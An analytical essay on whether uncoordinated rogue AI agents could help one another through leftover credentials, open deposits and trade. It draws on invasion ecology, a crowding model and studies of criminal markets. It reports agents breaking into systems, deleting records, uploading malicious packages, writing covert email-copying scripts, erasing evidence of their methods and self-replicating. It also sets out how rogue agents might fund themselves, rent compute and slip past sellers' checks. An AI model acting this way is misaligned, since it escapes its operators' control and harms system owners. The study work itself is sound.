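# Whether uncoordinated rogue AI agents could help one another through shared infrastructure

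## What it would mean for rogue agents to help one another

People who break into computers often get help from people they have never met. One intruder pays a broker for access to a server that the broker has already hacked. Another gets in with a password that an earlier intruder left in a public file. The broker sold access deliberately, but the earlier intruder didn't intend to help anyone and may never learn that somebody else used the password.

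AI agents have begun to break into computers. An AI agent is a program in which a language model (the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude) works towards a goal set by a person and chooses its own steps. It runs a command, reads the result and then picks the next command. In 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both disclosed that their agents had entered systems without authorisation. Agents from rival companies have no known common plan, but they use the same internet and often the same cloud platforms and code libraries, so one agent's break-in might make another's easier even though nobody built them to cooperate.

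### Rogue agents and the things they could share

A rogue agent is an AI agent taking actions that its operator (the company or person running it) did not authorise and would stop if aware of them. The agent need not be hostile or have escaped permanently. An agent that takes one forbidden step during a test and then finishes its task counts as rogue.

Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) dismisses the word "rogue" as an unhelpful anthropomorphism that suits headlines and obscures the real issues. The complaint is fair where the word suggests a motive, but much less so where it only marks a gap between what an operator permitted and what an agent did. Rowan Howard-Jones, who helped investigate a group of agents on the Chinese company Tencent's cloud in autumn 2026, uses the word in the second sense. In Mint's *Rogue Chinese bots* (2026), she roughly defines a rogue agent as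 one that acts outside the bounds of its task, often by way of third-party sites. If she asks an agent for her bank balance and forgets to supply her login details, she said, the agent should not end up hacking the bank. "Loss of control" is a stricter term. According to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’* (2026), a United Nations scientific panel uses it for a situation in which humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent can be rogue without meeting that definition, since its operator may be able to shut it down as soon as somebody looks.

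An agent that criminals build to do exactly what they ask is not rogue, because its operator authorised everything it does. Such agents still matter here because, like any other intruder, they can leave things behind and pick up what others have left.

Most of what an intruder could pass on is credentials, footholds, code or compute. A credential is anything a computer accepts as proof of permission, such as a password or an API key, which a program sends to an online service to identify the account to charge. A foothold is continuing access to a computer that somebody has broken into, for instance through a hidden account. Compute is processing power. Language models need a lot of it, so an agent cut off from its operator's machines would have to find some elsewhere. Shared infrastructure is the machines and services that unrelated parties all use, from cloud platforms to public code repositories.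 Two unconnected agents might find the same credential or hacked server there.

Compute is also a rival resource, because when one agent uses processor time, no other agent can use it. But any number of agents can use the same copied password until the owner cancels it, which heavy use may well prompt the owner to do.

### A test for help

One agent facilitates another when its activity makes the other more likely to succeed or reduces the effort it needs. Suppose agent A breaks into a server in March and agent B attacks the same server in May. Let p₁ be the probability that B succeeds, given what A did, and p₀ the probability that B would have succeeded if A had never acted and everything else had stayed the same. A facilitated B if p₁ is greater than p₀. A also facilitated B if B would have got in either way but spent less time or compute because of A.

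Under this definition, B can use something A left behind without being helped by it. Suppose B uses a password A left behind, but the server's owner had posted the same password in a public repository where B would have found it a minute later. In that case p₁ equals p₀. B can also benefit without using anything of A's, for example if A had switched off the server's alarms. A can also make things worse for B, since a clumsy break-in by A may lead the owner to change every password, which pushes p₁ below p₀. An investigator who finds A's password in B's records has therefore shown that B used it. To show that it helped, the investigator also needs to estimate what B would have done without the password, which no log records directly.

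Ecologists have studied a similar problem for longer, in organisms that don't plan together. In 1999 Simberloff and Von Holle proposed "invasional meltdown", in which a group of non-native species make it easier for one another to invade, so that new arrivals and their effects accumulate faster and faster (definition quoted in Ricciardi and Simberloff, *Revisiting invasional meltdown*, 2025). The older theory of biotic resistance predicts the reverse, because each species that settles adds a competitor and makes it harder for the next one to get in.

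Invasional meltdown can occur between species that don't cooperate and have no shared history. On Californian citrus trees, the Argentine ant protects an Asian scale insect from its predators. In the forests of north-eastern North America, European earthworms raise the nitrogen in the soil, and Japanese barberry spreads as a result. The help can also be one-sided. Simberloff and Von Holle counted cases in which one species gained and the other was unaffected. Similarly, an intruder who leaves a password behind is unaffected when a stranger uses it.

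### Why helping one is not the same as helping many

The ecological literature is most useful for distinguishing help to an individual from faster growth of its population, which discussions of AI agents can easily miss. Showing that an individual was helped is a much weaker finding. Ricciardi and Simberloff give pollination as an example. When a foreign insect pollinates a foreign plant, observers usually record this as facilitation, but the plant's population will grow as a result only if a lack of pollination was limiting it.

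The same reasoning applies to agents. A leaked key may save one agent an hour of work, but it raises the total number of intrusions only if lack of access was limiting them. If the hard part is getting out of a test environment, or running for long without the operator noticing, more leaked keys would lead to few additional intrusions.

Simberloff (2006) reviewed his own idea in *Invasional meltdown 6 years later*. Several experiments gave strong evidence that one introduced species had raised the population of another, but nobody had conclusively demonstrated a full meltdown, with an accelerating number of introduced species. Most of the supposed cases were plausible long-term stories based on short observations of two species, and proven cases in which both species benefited were especially scarce. In *Two's company?*, Simberloff (2015) noted that the list of pairwise interactions was growing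 but that their consequences for whole populations mostly remained unproven. He also complained that many authors used "invasional meltdown" for any place with a lot of invaders.

*Structuring evidence for invasional meltdown* (Braga, Gómez-Aparicio and colleagues, 2017) was more favorable to the hypothesis, reporting broad support, though with biases and gaps in the evidence. The disagreement is smaller than it seems because it is largely about what counts as meltdown. Ricciardi and Simberloff point out that most tests have looked at pairs of species, and there is plenty of evidence that species in pairs help each other. They still say that researchers have rarely demonstrated the accelerating, many-species version.

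Their best example comes from Christmas Island in the Indian Ocean. The yellow crazy ant arrived there in the early 1900s and stayed scarce for decades. By the 1990s it had formed vast supercolonies, fed by the honeydew of recently introduced scale insects, and had devastated the island's red land crabs. The crabs had preyed on another invader, the giant African land snail, and had cleared away the leaf litter it feeds on. With the crabs gone, the snail spread. In *Invasional meltdown*, Green and colleagues (2011) modelled that spread across 750 sites over seven years and concluded that the ant supercolonies had permitted the invasion. It took a study of that size to support a single claim that one invader would not have spread without another.

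A dispute over the North American Great Lakes is arguably closer to the case of AI agents. DeVanna and colleagues argued in 2011 that the lakes had not seen a meltdown, because a single group of mussels accounted for most of the reported help, native species benefited about as often as foreign ones, and the species that benefited did not go on to help further invaders. Ricciardi and Simberloff reject all three points. They reply that the definition of a meltdown doesn't rule out one dominant helper, and that help to natives matters only if the natives then hold the invaders back. They counter the third point with an example in which the sea lamprey cut down the native lake trout, allowing the alewife to multiply and become food for the introduced Chinook salmon.

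Each objection has a counterpart among agents. One large incident could produce most of the usable leftovers. Human criminals can use a leaked password as easily as software can. And an agent that benefits from someone else's break-in may leave behind nothing that others can use. This last objection is the most serious for any claim of acceleration, because acceleration requires the agents that were helped to help others in turn. Agents also differ from snails in that a surviving snail can breed, while an agent that finishes its task and stops has no descendants to spread the benefit.

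### Four steps, from a common source to exchange

Agents found in the same place with the same key may have had anything from no contact to an ongoing conversation. These possibilities fall into four levels, ordered by how much the agents interact.

| Step | What an agent uses | Who made it available, and for whom | Has one agent helped another? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common source | For example, a key in a company's public code | People, usually by mistake | No |
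| Leftovers | Credentials, access, code or compute that still work | Another agent, in the course of its own task | Yes, incidentally |
| Open deposit | For example, a note or a tool in a public place | Another agent, for whichever agent finds it | Yes, deliberately |
| Exchange | Replies, a share of the work, or goods for payment | Another agent, in dealings with this one | Yes, and usually both ways |

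Only leftovers count as one agent incidentally helping another. Agents that draw on a common source get no help from each other, and deposits and exchange are not incidental.

The Tencent case shows how easily a common source could be mistaken for agents helping one another. Eicher, Elasky and colleagues (2026), in *We found a Chinese fleet*, followed a large group of agents on Tencent's cloud between 28 September and 8 October 2026. The agents were trying to use Amap, Alibaba's map service, to answer questions about places in China, such as which entrance to Chengdu Zoo most people use. According to TechRadar's *'Some agents exhibited unintended web-browsing behavior'* (2026), the investigators logged more than 2,600 attempts to extract the data. Most failed, but a key and security code that another company had exposed in its public source code did return real place data.

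Eicher and colleagues found no evidence of collaboration, although many agents with one aim, some of them using other people's keys, look like a coordinated operation. Tencent, which said it had been using the agents to evaluate other firms' models, reported none either. The agents did seem to share inputs, and agents that start from the same material can be expected to try the same ways of getting access. If any one agent had been absent, the others would still have found the exposed key. If one agent had stolen a key from a private system and left it somewhere public, and a second agent had then used it, that would have been a case of leftovers.

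Some cases are hard to classify. A list of passwords that human thieves dump online is a common source, because people exposed it. If an agent copies that list to a second site, the copy is a leftover, but it helps a later agent only if the second site is easier to find than the first. Whether a file is a leftover or an open deposit depends on the agent's purpose in writing it, so the same file could be either. Evidence of that purpose has to come from the file's form (instructions addressed to other agents are hard to explain as a leftover) or from records of what the agent was doing when it wrote the file. A single incident can also include several steps, and the OpenAI agents that broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 certainly got as far as exchanging messages.

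### Trade between strangers

Trade between two agents is a form of exchange, because the buyer and seller have to deal with each other. It still needs separate treatment, because the buyers do not have to deal with one another. Ten intruders can rent servers from one supplier without knowing about one another. Each does better than it would have without the supplier, and the supplier need not care what any of them is doing.

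In market-mediated facilitation, help comes through buying and selling, typically of hosting, malware delivery and access to hacked networks. Buyers can also help one another indirectly. If nine customers' payments keep a supplier in business, they help a tenth customer they have never met. A rogue agent could in principle join such a market as a customer of human sellers, with no other agent involved. So even if agents were found not to coordinate, they could still help one another through trade, and if they were found unable to pay for anything, they could still use what other agents left behind.

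### The rogue agents known by late 2026

Most of the documented rogue agents overstepped while their developers were testing or training them. A November 2026 survey of cases in Hindustan Times lists four incidents that Anthropic disclosed between July and September, all in evaluations mistakenly connected to the internet. In one, a model reached a real business whose name resembled that of its fictional target, downloaded user data and deleted records. In another, a model uploaded a malicious software package that real systems then installed. The most recent case in the survey, which OpenAI disclosed on 18 November, was milder. An agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them.

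The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British organisation that tracks reported loss-of-control incidents, counted 11.3 a day in the 30 days to 7 August, compared with an earlier peak of 10.5 a day in March. Such counts rise with public attention as well as with the behaviour itself. People have also built agents to attack. Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (2026) describes one that the security firm Symantec caught looking for exposed AI services.

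METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, examined how far an unauthorised group of agents could get inside an AI company, with access to internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. In its Frontier Risk Report, summarised in its *Progress Report March - June 2026*, METR concluded that these companies' agents could plausibly have set up a small "rogue deployment", in which agents keep working on their own although nobody has approved it or knows about it, and that they plausibly had reasons to try. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation, or kept one going against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected sturdier deployments to become substantially more plausible within months.

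Public reports up to late November 2026 describe no lasting population of rogue agents that finds its own compute and replaces the members it loses. The closest result comes from a simplified laboratory experiment that Anthropic published on 12 October, in which the model GLM-5.2 completed a full cycle of copying itself between test machines, according to UA.News' *Autonomous AI Could Spread Over the Internet* (2026). Engadget's *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* (2026) reports that the network was emulated and the break-in trivial. In the same article, Michael Bailey of Georgia Tech, who has studied internet worms since the early 2000s, said that he expects self-replicating models but that they are still in the future.

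In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, forecast that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the internet with a persistent botnet (a network of hijacked machines). IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* (2026) reports that some people suspected a superintelligence when outages hit Microsoft, the US Federal Aviation Administration and JPMorgan Chase in November, but investigators traced the failures to ordinary technical faults. Until a lasting population of rogue agents exists, nobody can measure whether what agents leave behind makes it grow. Until then, the evidence can only help answer the narrower question of whether one agent got further because of what another had done.

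## What trade and leftovers each require

A rogue agent that needs a server to run on could rent one from a stranger or log in to a machine that another intruder has already hacked. Renting requires money and a seller willing to deal with the agent. The hacked machine is free, but it must still be accessible when the agent finds it and powerful enough for what the agent wants to run.

### What an agent needs in order to trade

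The obvious obstacle to trade is getting money. *Self-Sovereign Agent* (2026) describes how an agent could pay for its own upkeep. The agent has to earn revenue, hold it in a cryptocurrency wallet that it controls, and spend it on inference (running the language model), compute, storage and transaction fees, while keeping a reserve for bad periods. Once its savings pass a set level, it can rent another machine and start a copy of itself there. The scheme works only if income covers costs and sellers of inference and compute accept digital payment.

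*Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (2025) argues that cryptocurrency converts into goods and services so easily that the ability to acquire it is virtually the ability to acquire resources. The paper notes that evaluations of self-replication test whether a model can set up a Bitcoin wallet. To buy anything, an agent must also get funds into the wallet, which is harder than setting it up. Researchers have also studied language-model agents as traders in stocks and cryptocurrency, but an agent that can place trades doesn't necessarily make money from them.

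An agent that can spend its operator's money might not have to earn any. Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026, lets cardholders authorise an agent to complete purchases, according to *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a study for the Australian government (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026). The merchant and the banks on both sides can tell that an agent made the payment, which should make a rogue purchase easier to trace. Operators can also cap an agent's total spending, which Reid and colleagues suggest as one limit on runaway copying, but a cap doesn't stop an agent from using a password it has found.

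Trade also requires trust, because in most sales one side has to go first, and a buyer who pays first may get nothing. According to Reid and colleagues, no central authority on the open internet vouches for an unknown agent. Evidence of honesty builds up only over repeated dealings, and a party that cheats can come back under a new name. It can also fake the evidence, for example through a Sybil attack, in which it registers many identities that recommend one another. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents. This doesn't prove fraud, since one person can run many agents honestly, but it suggests that a long list of satisfied customers is weak evidence of honesty.

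Agents seem fairly easy to cheat, too. Reid and colleagues cite a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, in which a hidden adversary tries to pass as a cooperative player. Agents playing the adversary won 70% of games, although the game is roughly even among competent human players. In separate experiments, one persuasive adversary in a group debate cut the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues think this is partly because training disposes agents to cooperate, and advise organisations to assume that any unknown counterparty may be hostile.

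These results probably overstate the problem for simple purchases. A player in Werewolf has to rely on what the other players say, whereas an agent that rents a server by the hour can log in and check that it works. Trust matters more when the buyer can't inspect the goods immediately, as with a promise of access next week or a tool that might contain hidden instructions.

The supplier also has to keep the service running by repairing rented machines that break down and replacing addresses that other networks block. This makes the service more dependable than a leftover, but it also makes customers depend on the same supplier. Reid and colleagues describe a hypothetical community-run server that offers tools to agents at dozens of unrelated organisations. When an attacker compromises the server, the same malicious instructions reach all of them within hours. Customers would likewise all lose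 service at once if their supplier went bankrupt or the police seized its machines.

Finally, the seller has to be willing. A legitimate cloud company would presumably refuse a customer it knew to be a rogue agent, but Reid and colleagues warn that a party in an open environment may be unable to tell whether it is dealing with an AI agent at all. The anonymity that makes it hard for an agent to trust a seller can therefore also help the agent get past the seller's checks. Making the purchase may not be hard either, since models in the UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* did well at obtaining compute and worse at keeping access to it. A willing seller can also change its mind, and an agent that rents by the month needs the seller's consent every month.

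### What makes a leftover useful

An agent that uses leftovers can skip all of these conditions, but it faces others. The leftovers have to last until the agent arrives. Passwords and footholds last until the owner notices and acts, which may happen sooner if the break-in was noisy. A careful intruder may also erase its traces. Futurism's *Top AI Models Showing Disturbing Behavior as They Become More Advanced* (2026) describes an internal OpenAI model that ignored an instruction to use particular software, then inserted code to erase evidence of how it had reached its answer. An agent that did the same during an intrusion could leave less for others to use.

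The next agent also has to find the leftover without anyone telling it where to look. This is easy in a shared folder. Reid and colleagues recount a case from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies each have their own computer and share a group chat and file storage. In mid-2025, four of them were organising an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a contact list of 93 people. o3 asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet to look the list up, and Claude Sonnet created an empty file named like an exported mailing list. Every agent that later came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents spent four days searching, even though people repeatedly told them there was no list.

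The Village agents had a common project and could talk to one another, so they were not uncoordinated. But the file influenced them without anyone sending a message about it, which is how a leftover would have to work. It also wasted more than eight hours of each agent's time, so a leftover can set other agents back.

A password is less likely to mislead in this way, because the agent that finds it can try it. Code and data are harder to check. Reid and colleagues cite experiments in which poisoned tool descriptions on live servers were highly effective against agents, and others in which instructions hidden in shared "skill" files got past the safeguards of four major agent frameworks. An agent that picks up an abandoned tool therefore has much the same trust problem as one that buys a tool from a stranger.

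Even a genuine leftover may be no use to a different agent. A hacked home router, for example, would not help a rogue frontier system much. Running a large model means loading its weights, the numbers that training produces, onto suitable hardware. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that a rogue frontier system would have to copy out or recreate its weights, and might then need specialised infrastructure and much more hardware.

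*Personality self-replicators* considers agents with almost the opposite needs. An agent built on OpenClaw, an open-source framework, consists of a few text files, and the framework sends prompts to a language model that may be running elsewhere. Such an agent only has to copy its files to replicate, but it relies more heavily on outside resources. A leaked key to a model provider could keep it running, but might be of little use to an agent that carries its own weights.

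Agents that can run on smaller models can use more kinds of machines. Guan, Blanchard and colleagues built an experimental worm that runs open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, on the machines it compromises. Anthropic showed in October 2026 that 15 inexpensive Android TV boxes could together run a relatively large model, though slowly, according to Cybernews' *Self-replicating AI models could soon usurp your fridge, Anthropic warns*. If agents can run on such devices, many more footholds become worth finding.

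Lastly, the first agent must not have locked others out of the resource or used it up. An intruder can change the password, and some malware removes competing malware from a machine. Agents that use copies of the same key draw on one account, and if it has a spending limit, each agent's use leaves less for the others. Once they reach the limit, the key is useless to everyone until the next billing period.

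### A simple model of crowding

Whether each agent gets more as their number grows depends on how much the agents leave behind and how much they use up. A small model with invented numbers, for illustration only, shows how these two amounts interact.

Let *R* be the stock of usable resources on the internet. People expose *b* new ones each week, and each of *N* agents leaves behind *a* more. Repairs remove resources at a rate *δ* per week, so a resource lasts 1/*δ* weeks on average if nothing else removes it. Each agent finds a share *s* of the stock each week. In this example, *b* = 1,000, *a* = 2, *s* = 0.001 and *δ* = 0.5, which gives an average lifetime of two weeks.

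The stock settles where weekly arrivals equal weekly losses. Arrivals are b + aN. If use does not exhaust a resource, as with a copied password, repair is the only loss and removes δR a week. Setting the two equal gives

R = (b + aN)/δ

If each find takes the resource out of the stock, the agents between them also remove sNR a week, and so

R = (b + aN)/(δ + sN)

In both cases each agent finds sR a week. A lone agent finds about 2. The table gives the results for 1,000 agents, with different amounts left behind.

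| Left by each agent per week (a) | Found by each agent per week if resources are not rival | Found by each agent per week if resources are rival |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 5 | 12 | 4 |

When resources are not rival, anything the other agents leave is a gain. If 1,000 agents each leave 2 resources a week (a = 2), each finds three times what it would find alone. When resources are rival, the same agents leaving the same amount are no better off than one agent by itself, because they use up resources quickly enough to cancel the benefit of the 2,000 a week they add to the 1,000 that people expose. If each leaves only 0.5, each finds half what it would find alone.

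The break-even point in the rival case follows from comparing the stock with agents to the stock without them. The agents help on balance if

(b + aN)/(δ + sN) > b/δ

Multiplying out gives δb + δaN > δb + sbN, and cancelling leaves

a > sb/δ

The right-hand side is what an agent would find if it had only the resources that people expose. So agents help one another on balance only if each leaves more than that, which here means more than 2 a week. N cancels out, so the rule is the same for any number of agents. When N is very large, the supply from people hardly matters, and each agent finds roughly as much as each one leaves.

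A rival resource, such as a server, can return to the stock if the agent that took it over abandons it in working order after finishing its task, but not if the agent wipes or keeps it. The outcome for the whole group can therefore depend on how agents finish their tasks, which operators may not think of as a security question.

Owners can respond to this activity by repairing faster. If δ rises to 1.5, the average resource lasts less than five days. With a = 2 and non-rival resources, the stock falls from 6,000 to 2,000, and each of the 1,000 agents finds 2 a week, down from 6. If resources are rival, each finds 1.2 a week.

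Whether the agents are still helping one another then depends on why the owners sped up repairs. If the owners would have done so anyway, a lone agent would now find only 0.67 a week, and the others still triple that to 2. If the owners sped up because of the agents, the comparison should be with a lone agent under the original, slower repairs. That agent also found 2 a week, so the others no longer help. Repairing three times as fast cancels the gain because the agents had tripled the weekly supply.

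The model also shows what acceleration would take. Suppose agents leave nothing by default, but each find leads to k new leftovers, perhaps because one password opens a machine that holds others. A non-rival resource lasts two weeks, and in that time 1,000 agents find it twice in total. If k = 0.5, each resource leads to one new leftover before it disappears, so the thousand that people expose each week add to the stock, which grows until something outside the model stops it. If k = 0.4, the stock levels off, with each agent finding 10 leftovers a week.

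Growth is harder to sustain when leftovers are rival, meaning that only one agent can use each of them. An agent has only a two-in-three chance of reaching a leftover before the owner repairs it, so each find would have to produce an average of one and a half new leftovers to keep the chain going. Ecologists have rarely managed to demonstrate this kind of chain among invasive species, and it is a much stronger condition than one agent having helped another.

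The model treats all resources as equally useful, although an agent that needs one working key gains little from extra ones. It also holds the number of agents fixed, so it can't show whether better-supplied agents would multiply. Finally, it leaves human intruders out of N, though they should count because they draw on the same stock and leave things in it.

Bought resources don't fit these equations, because supply can respond to demand. If more customers want hosting, a supplier can rent more machines and charge for them. In contrast, people don't expose more passwords when more agents look for them. For rival resources such as compute, this gives trade an advantage over leftovers as the number of agents grows, if they can pay.

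### Could a rogue agent support itself?

Earlier work on how rogue agents might survive treated money as central. METR studied the question in 2024, calling it rogue replication. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), which cites METR's work from that year, lists what an agent would have to do: earn money to fund itself, acquire compute, install and maintain copies on new systems, and adapt to security measures. It regards this combination as different in kind from other dangerous capabilities, because monitoring or switching off the original servers would no longer stop the agent.

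A rogue agent trying to earn money would have to compete with AI that people direct. Someone who wants code written can already buy it from a company with a bank account and a support desk, and an AI running scams for a criminal doesn't have to hide from its operator. But a rogue agent has no owner who expects a profit, so it could survive on work that covers its costs but pays too little to interest anyone else. Competition is therefore a bigger obstacle to growth than to survival. An agent that relies on compute it finds, rather than buys, also has human rivals. These intruders take footholds it could have used and give owners a reason to repair their systems faster, though they also leave behind credentials it could use.

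Some of the evidence on ability has changed quickly. *The AI Risk Spectrum* reported that GPT-5 could complete software tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours and 17 minutes, with a 50% success rate. It estimated that autonomous replication would require completing tasks that take weeks. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes the MirrorCode benchmark, in which agents recreate complex programs without seeing the original code. Current agents can complete some tasks in it that would take people weeks.

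Even so, agents might not be able to run a business for weeks. Reid and colleagues call software something of an exception among agents' tasks, because a program can check the output and mistakes surface quickly. Agents struggle more with long-term planning, where nothing confirms that a plan is good and early mistakes compound. Staying funded and online looks more like long-term planning than rewriting a known program.

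METR's later *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covered only agents inside AI companies, which run on their developer's machines and wouldn't have to earn money or look for footholds to stay online. We can therefore infer little from its conclusions about whether an agent could support itself outside those companies.

Anthropic addressed that more directly in its October post on self-replication, which also reported the TV-box experiment. Cybernews quotes the researchers as saying they could imagine a slow "digital slime mold" living on poorly secured devices, a model that breaks into data centres, or one that scams people for compute credits. The scam is a form of the money route, while the other two depend on taking compute from its owners. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic thought the likely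 form was a slow spread across widely available, insecure devices.

In simplified tests, models with fewer than 30 billion parameters (the usual measure of a model's size) could carry out many of the separate steps of autonomous replication but struggled to complete the whole sequence. Anthropic nevertheless projected that small models would be able to replicate autonomously by the end of 2026 if they kept improving at their historical rate.

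Outside experts disagreed about how seriously to take the post. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, found it an interesting technical paper with more than a hint of "vendor exaggeration", according to Global News' *Rogue AI models could self-replicate in your smart ovens or TVs* (2026). Zhengxiong Li of the University of Colorado Denver thought the results worrying even under controlled conditions. Chris Canal, whose company EquiStamp tests models, told Engadget he would have expected to start worrying in summer 2027 but that Anthropic might know better. Michael Bailey, the Georgia Tech worm researcher, expects AI to change the economics between attackers and defenders by automating work that people used to do, such as adapting malware to each new type of device, but he did not think Anthropic had demonstrated that part convincingly.

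Some kinds of rogue activity depend more on self-support than others. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) distinguishes two kinds that have happened, breaking into other people's systems and breaking out of a test environment, from two that remain hypothetical, full escape and insider infiltration. One working password can be enough for a break-in, but a fully escaped agent would need a steady supply of compute for as long as it ran, whether it paid for it or took it.

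### Are similar agents really uncoordinated?

Agents are uncoordinated, in the sense used so far, if they exchange no messages and follow no common plan. One could object that copies of the same model don't need messages or a plan to act alike. Given similar tasks, they may look in the same places and choose the same targets, and a thousand of them may behave rather like one agent running a thousand times.

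A large population of agents can run on very few models. According to IBTimes UK, an internal OpenAI prototype called IM1 drove most of the activity that led to the Hugging Face break-in in July, and agents based on another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, joined in parts of it. Models from different developers also resemble one another. Reid and colleagues cite an evaluation of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues, which found that when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time. Two models guessing at random among three wrong answers would agree a third of the time. However, the study compared answers to test questions, and agents looking for credentials might be more or less alike.

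But agents that behave alike do not necessarily help one another, as the Tencent agents and their exposed key showed. Similarity can even reduce how much one agent helps another. A copy of agent A could probably break into anything A can, so A's leftovers save the copy some time but seldom give it access to anything new. A weaker agent gains more from A's leftovers, as long as it looks where A left them and can use them.

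But similarity also makes leftovers easier to find and use. Copies are likely to save files where other copies would look, in formats those copies can read. Suppose agents in the model above find one another's leftovers twice as easily as they find what people expose. With 1,000 agents leaving 2 each, weekly finds per agent rise from 6 to 10 if resources are not rival. If resources are rival, weekly finds rise only from 2 to about 2.3, because the agents also use up the leftovers faster.

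The word "uncoordinated" would be harder to apply to agents that cooperated without any contact. An agent might work out that other copies of its model are probably facing the same obstacle and leave a note where a copy would look, which would be an open deposit. The July agents put the group first at times. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) quotes one whose written reasoning included "We should obey collective". The agent stalled at first, then was apparently persuaded to try an experiment that would make it fail individually.

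However, those agents were already exchanging messages. The agents in the laboratory studies that Reid and colleagues cite also interacted. In one study, populations of language models settled on shared conventions that nobody had given them. In another, agents prompted to consider what the others might do took on distinct roles without anyone assigning them. None of this evidence shows that agents that have never been in contact would make sacrifices for one another.

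Similarity among agents also makes the evidence weaker. If a thousand copies of an agent all use the same leaked key, that is closer to one observation than to a thousand, and a result from one model may not carry over to agents built on another. Investigators' analysis can also be less reliable if they use a model similar to the agents they are studying. METR's team relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the July incident, to read the incident's records. According to Mother Jones, the team noticed no specific cases of lying but was not confident that it would have detected any.

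An experiment could distinguish help from similarity between agents by running the same agents on the same tasks twice, with and without the earlier agents' leftovers. Agents that merely behave alike should do equally well both times, so worse results without the leftovers would show that the earlier agents had helped, however similar the models are.

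## What studies of criminal markets show

Criminals have sold services to one another online for about two decades, and researchers have studied some of these businesses by infiltrating them or examining records that police seized. As far as anyone knows, the buyers and sellers were people, but the records are detailed enough to show which parts of the trade need a person and which ran on software long before AI agents existed.

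### Break-ins sold by the thousand

A criminal who wants to run a program on ten thousand other people's computers can hire a pay-per-install service to install it. The service often buys access to the computers from affiliates, who infect them by their own methods and earn a commission on each one. Clients never have to deal with the affiliates or with one another.

Caballero, Grier and colleagues (*Measuring Pay-per-Install*, 2011) infiltrated four pay-per-install services between August 2010 and February 2011. They wrote programs that imitated the software each service used to fetch its clients' files, and ran most of them through connections in 15 countries. The programs collected just over a million downloads, containing 9,153 distinct files. A single month's downloads included at least 12 of the 20 most common malware families on a list the security firm FireEye published that summer.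 A thousand infected machines cost $100 to $180 in the regions most in demand, such as the United States and Britain, and $7 or $8 in the cheapest regions, mostly in Asia.

The services often installed programs from several unrelated clients on the same computer, and Caballero and colleagues saw no attempt to sell anyone exclusive use. Sharing a computer can hurt clients, because each extra program makes the owner more likely to notice the infection and remove everything. An affiliate still has a reason to add programs, since it earns money on every installation. Clients who share a supplier can therefore harm one another, much as agents do when their activity prompts owners to repair their systems faster.

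The trade also included more respectable businesses. *Investigating Commercial Pay-Per-Install and the Distribution of Unwanted Software* (2016) examined four of the largest networks that distribute nuisance programs such as ad injectors. It estimated that such networks drove over 60 million download attempts a week, nearly three times as many as malware did. Developers paid $0.10 to $1.50 per installation.

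These studies measure how much criminals use the services, but not how they would have managed without them. The prices are a clue, since a client who pays $150 for a thousand infected machines presumably could not infect them for less. Caballero and colleagues add that installations were cheap enough for criminals to rebuild a network of hijacked computers from scratch after defenders took it down.

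### How much crime goes through the market

Some crimes depend on a long chain of such purchases. *Framing Dependencies Introduced by Underground Commoditization* (Thomas, Huang and colleagues, 2015) describes a spammer who sells fake designer handbags on Twitter. The spammer buys fake accounts in bulk from a supplier, who in turn buys internet addresses and phone numbers and pays people to solve the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots. Other suppliers host the shop, process the card payments and ship the bags. The spammer needs to know only the direct suppliers.

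Thomas and colleagues divide the underground economy into profit centres, which take money from victims, and support centres, which sell services to other criminals. Support centres have running costs, so they can't survive unless money from victims eventually reaches them. Defenders can target support centres, because closing one can disrupt many schemes that would be hard to stop one at a time.

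It is less clear how typical this arrangement is. Thomas and colleagues called it an open question whether buying services had become widespread among criminals, and warned that researchers see little of the cautious criminals who avoid public forums. *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019) cites a later study of anonymous markets that found only niche parts of the chain for sale. Plenty of criminals evidently still do most of the work themselves or with regular partners.

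### Inside a seized hosting company

A rogue agent looking for a machine would probably be most interested in bulletproof hosting, in which a company rents servers to criminals and knowingly allows the misuse. In *The anatomy of bulletproof hosting*, written for the anti-spam organisation Spamhaus, Arnold (2025) ranks it among the most crucial enablers of cybercrime, though he complains that much of the reporting on it is sensational.

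Noroozian and colleagues had unusually good data on one such company, MaxiDed, a host registered in Dominica. Dutch and Thai police shut it down in May 2018 and seized its servers, and the researchers studied its records of orders, payments and prices from January 2011 onwards. The records agreed with a wiretap that police had run for more than two years, which gave the researchers good reason to trust them.

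MaxiDed, which owned no network, ran a marketplace where 14 outside merchants offered servers belonging to 394 legitimate hosting companies. It took 20% of each sale. Customers saw only the MaxiDed brand and didn't know the merchants existed. Most of the hosting companies probably didn't know their servers were being offered through MaxiDed. In a sample of servers from 22 reputable companies, public address records identified a reseller in only 24% of cases, and none of the records pointed to MaxiDed.

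MaxiDed had 6,782 paying customers, and about two-thirds of them bought at least one server on which it openly allowed some kind of abuse. These servers were not very expensive. The median price of a dedicated machine was $146 a month if the package allowed abuse and $95 if it did not. For a virtual server (a share of a larger machine), the medians were $35 and $25. Only packages that allowed the riskiest uses cost much more, at about three and a half times the price of an ordinary package.

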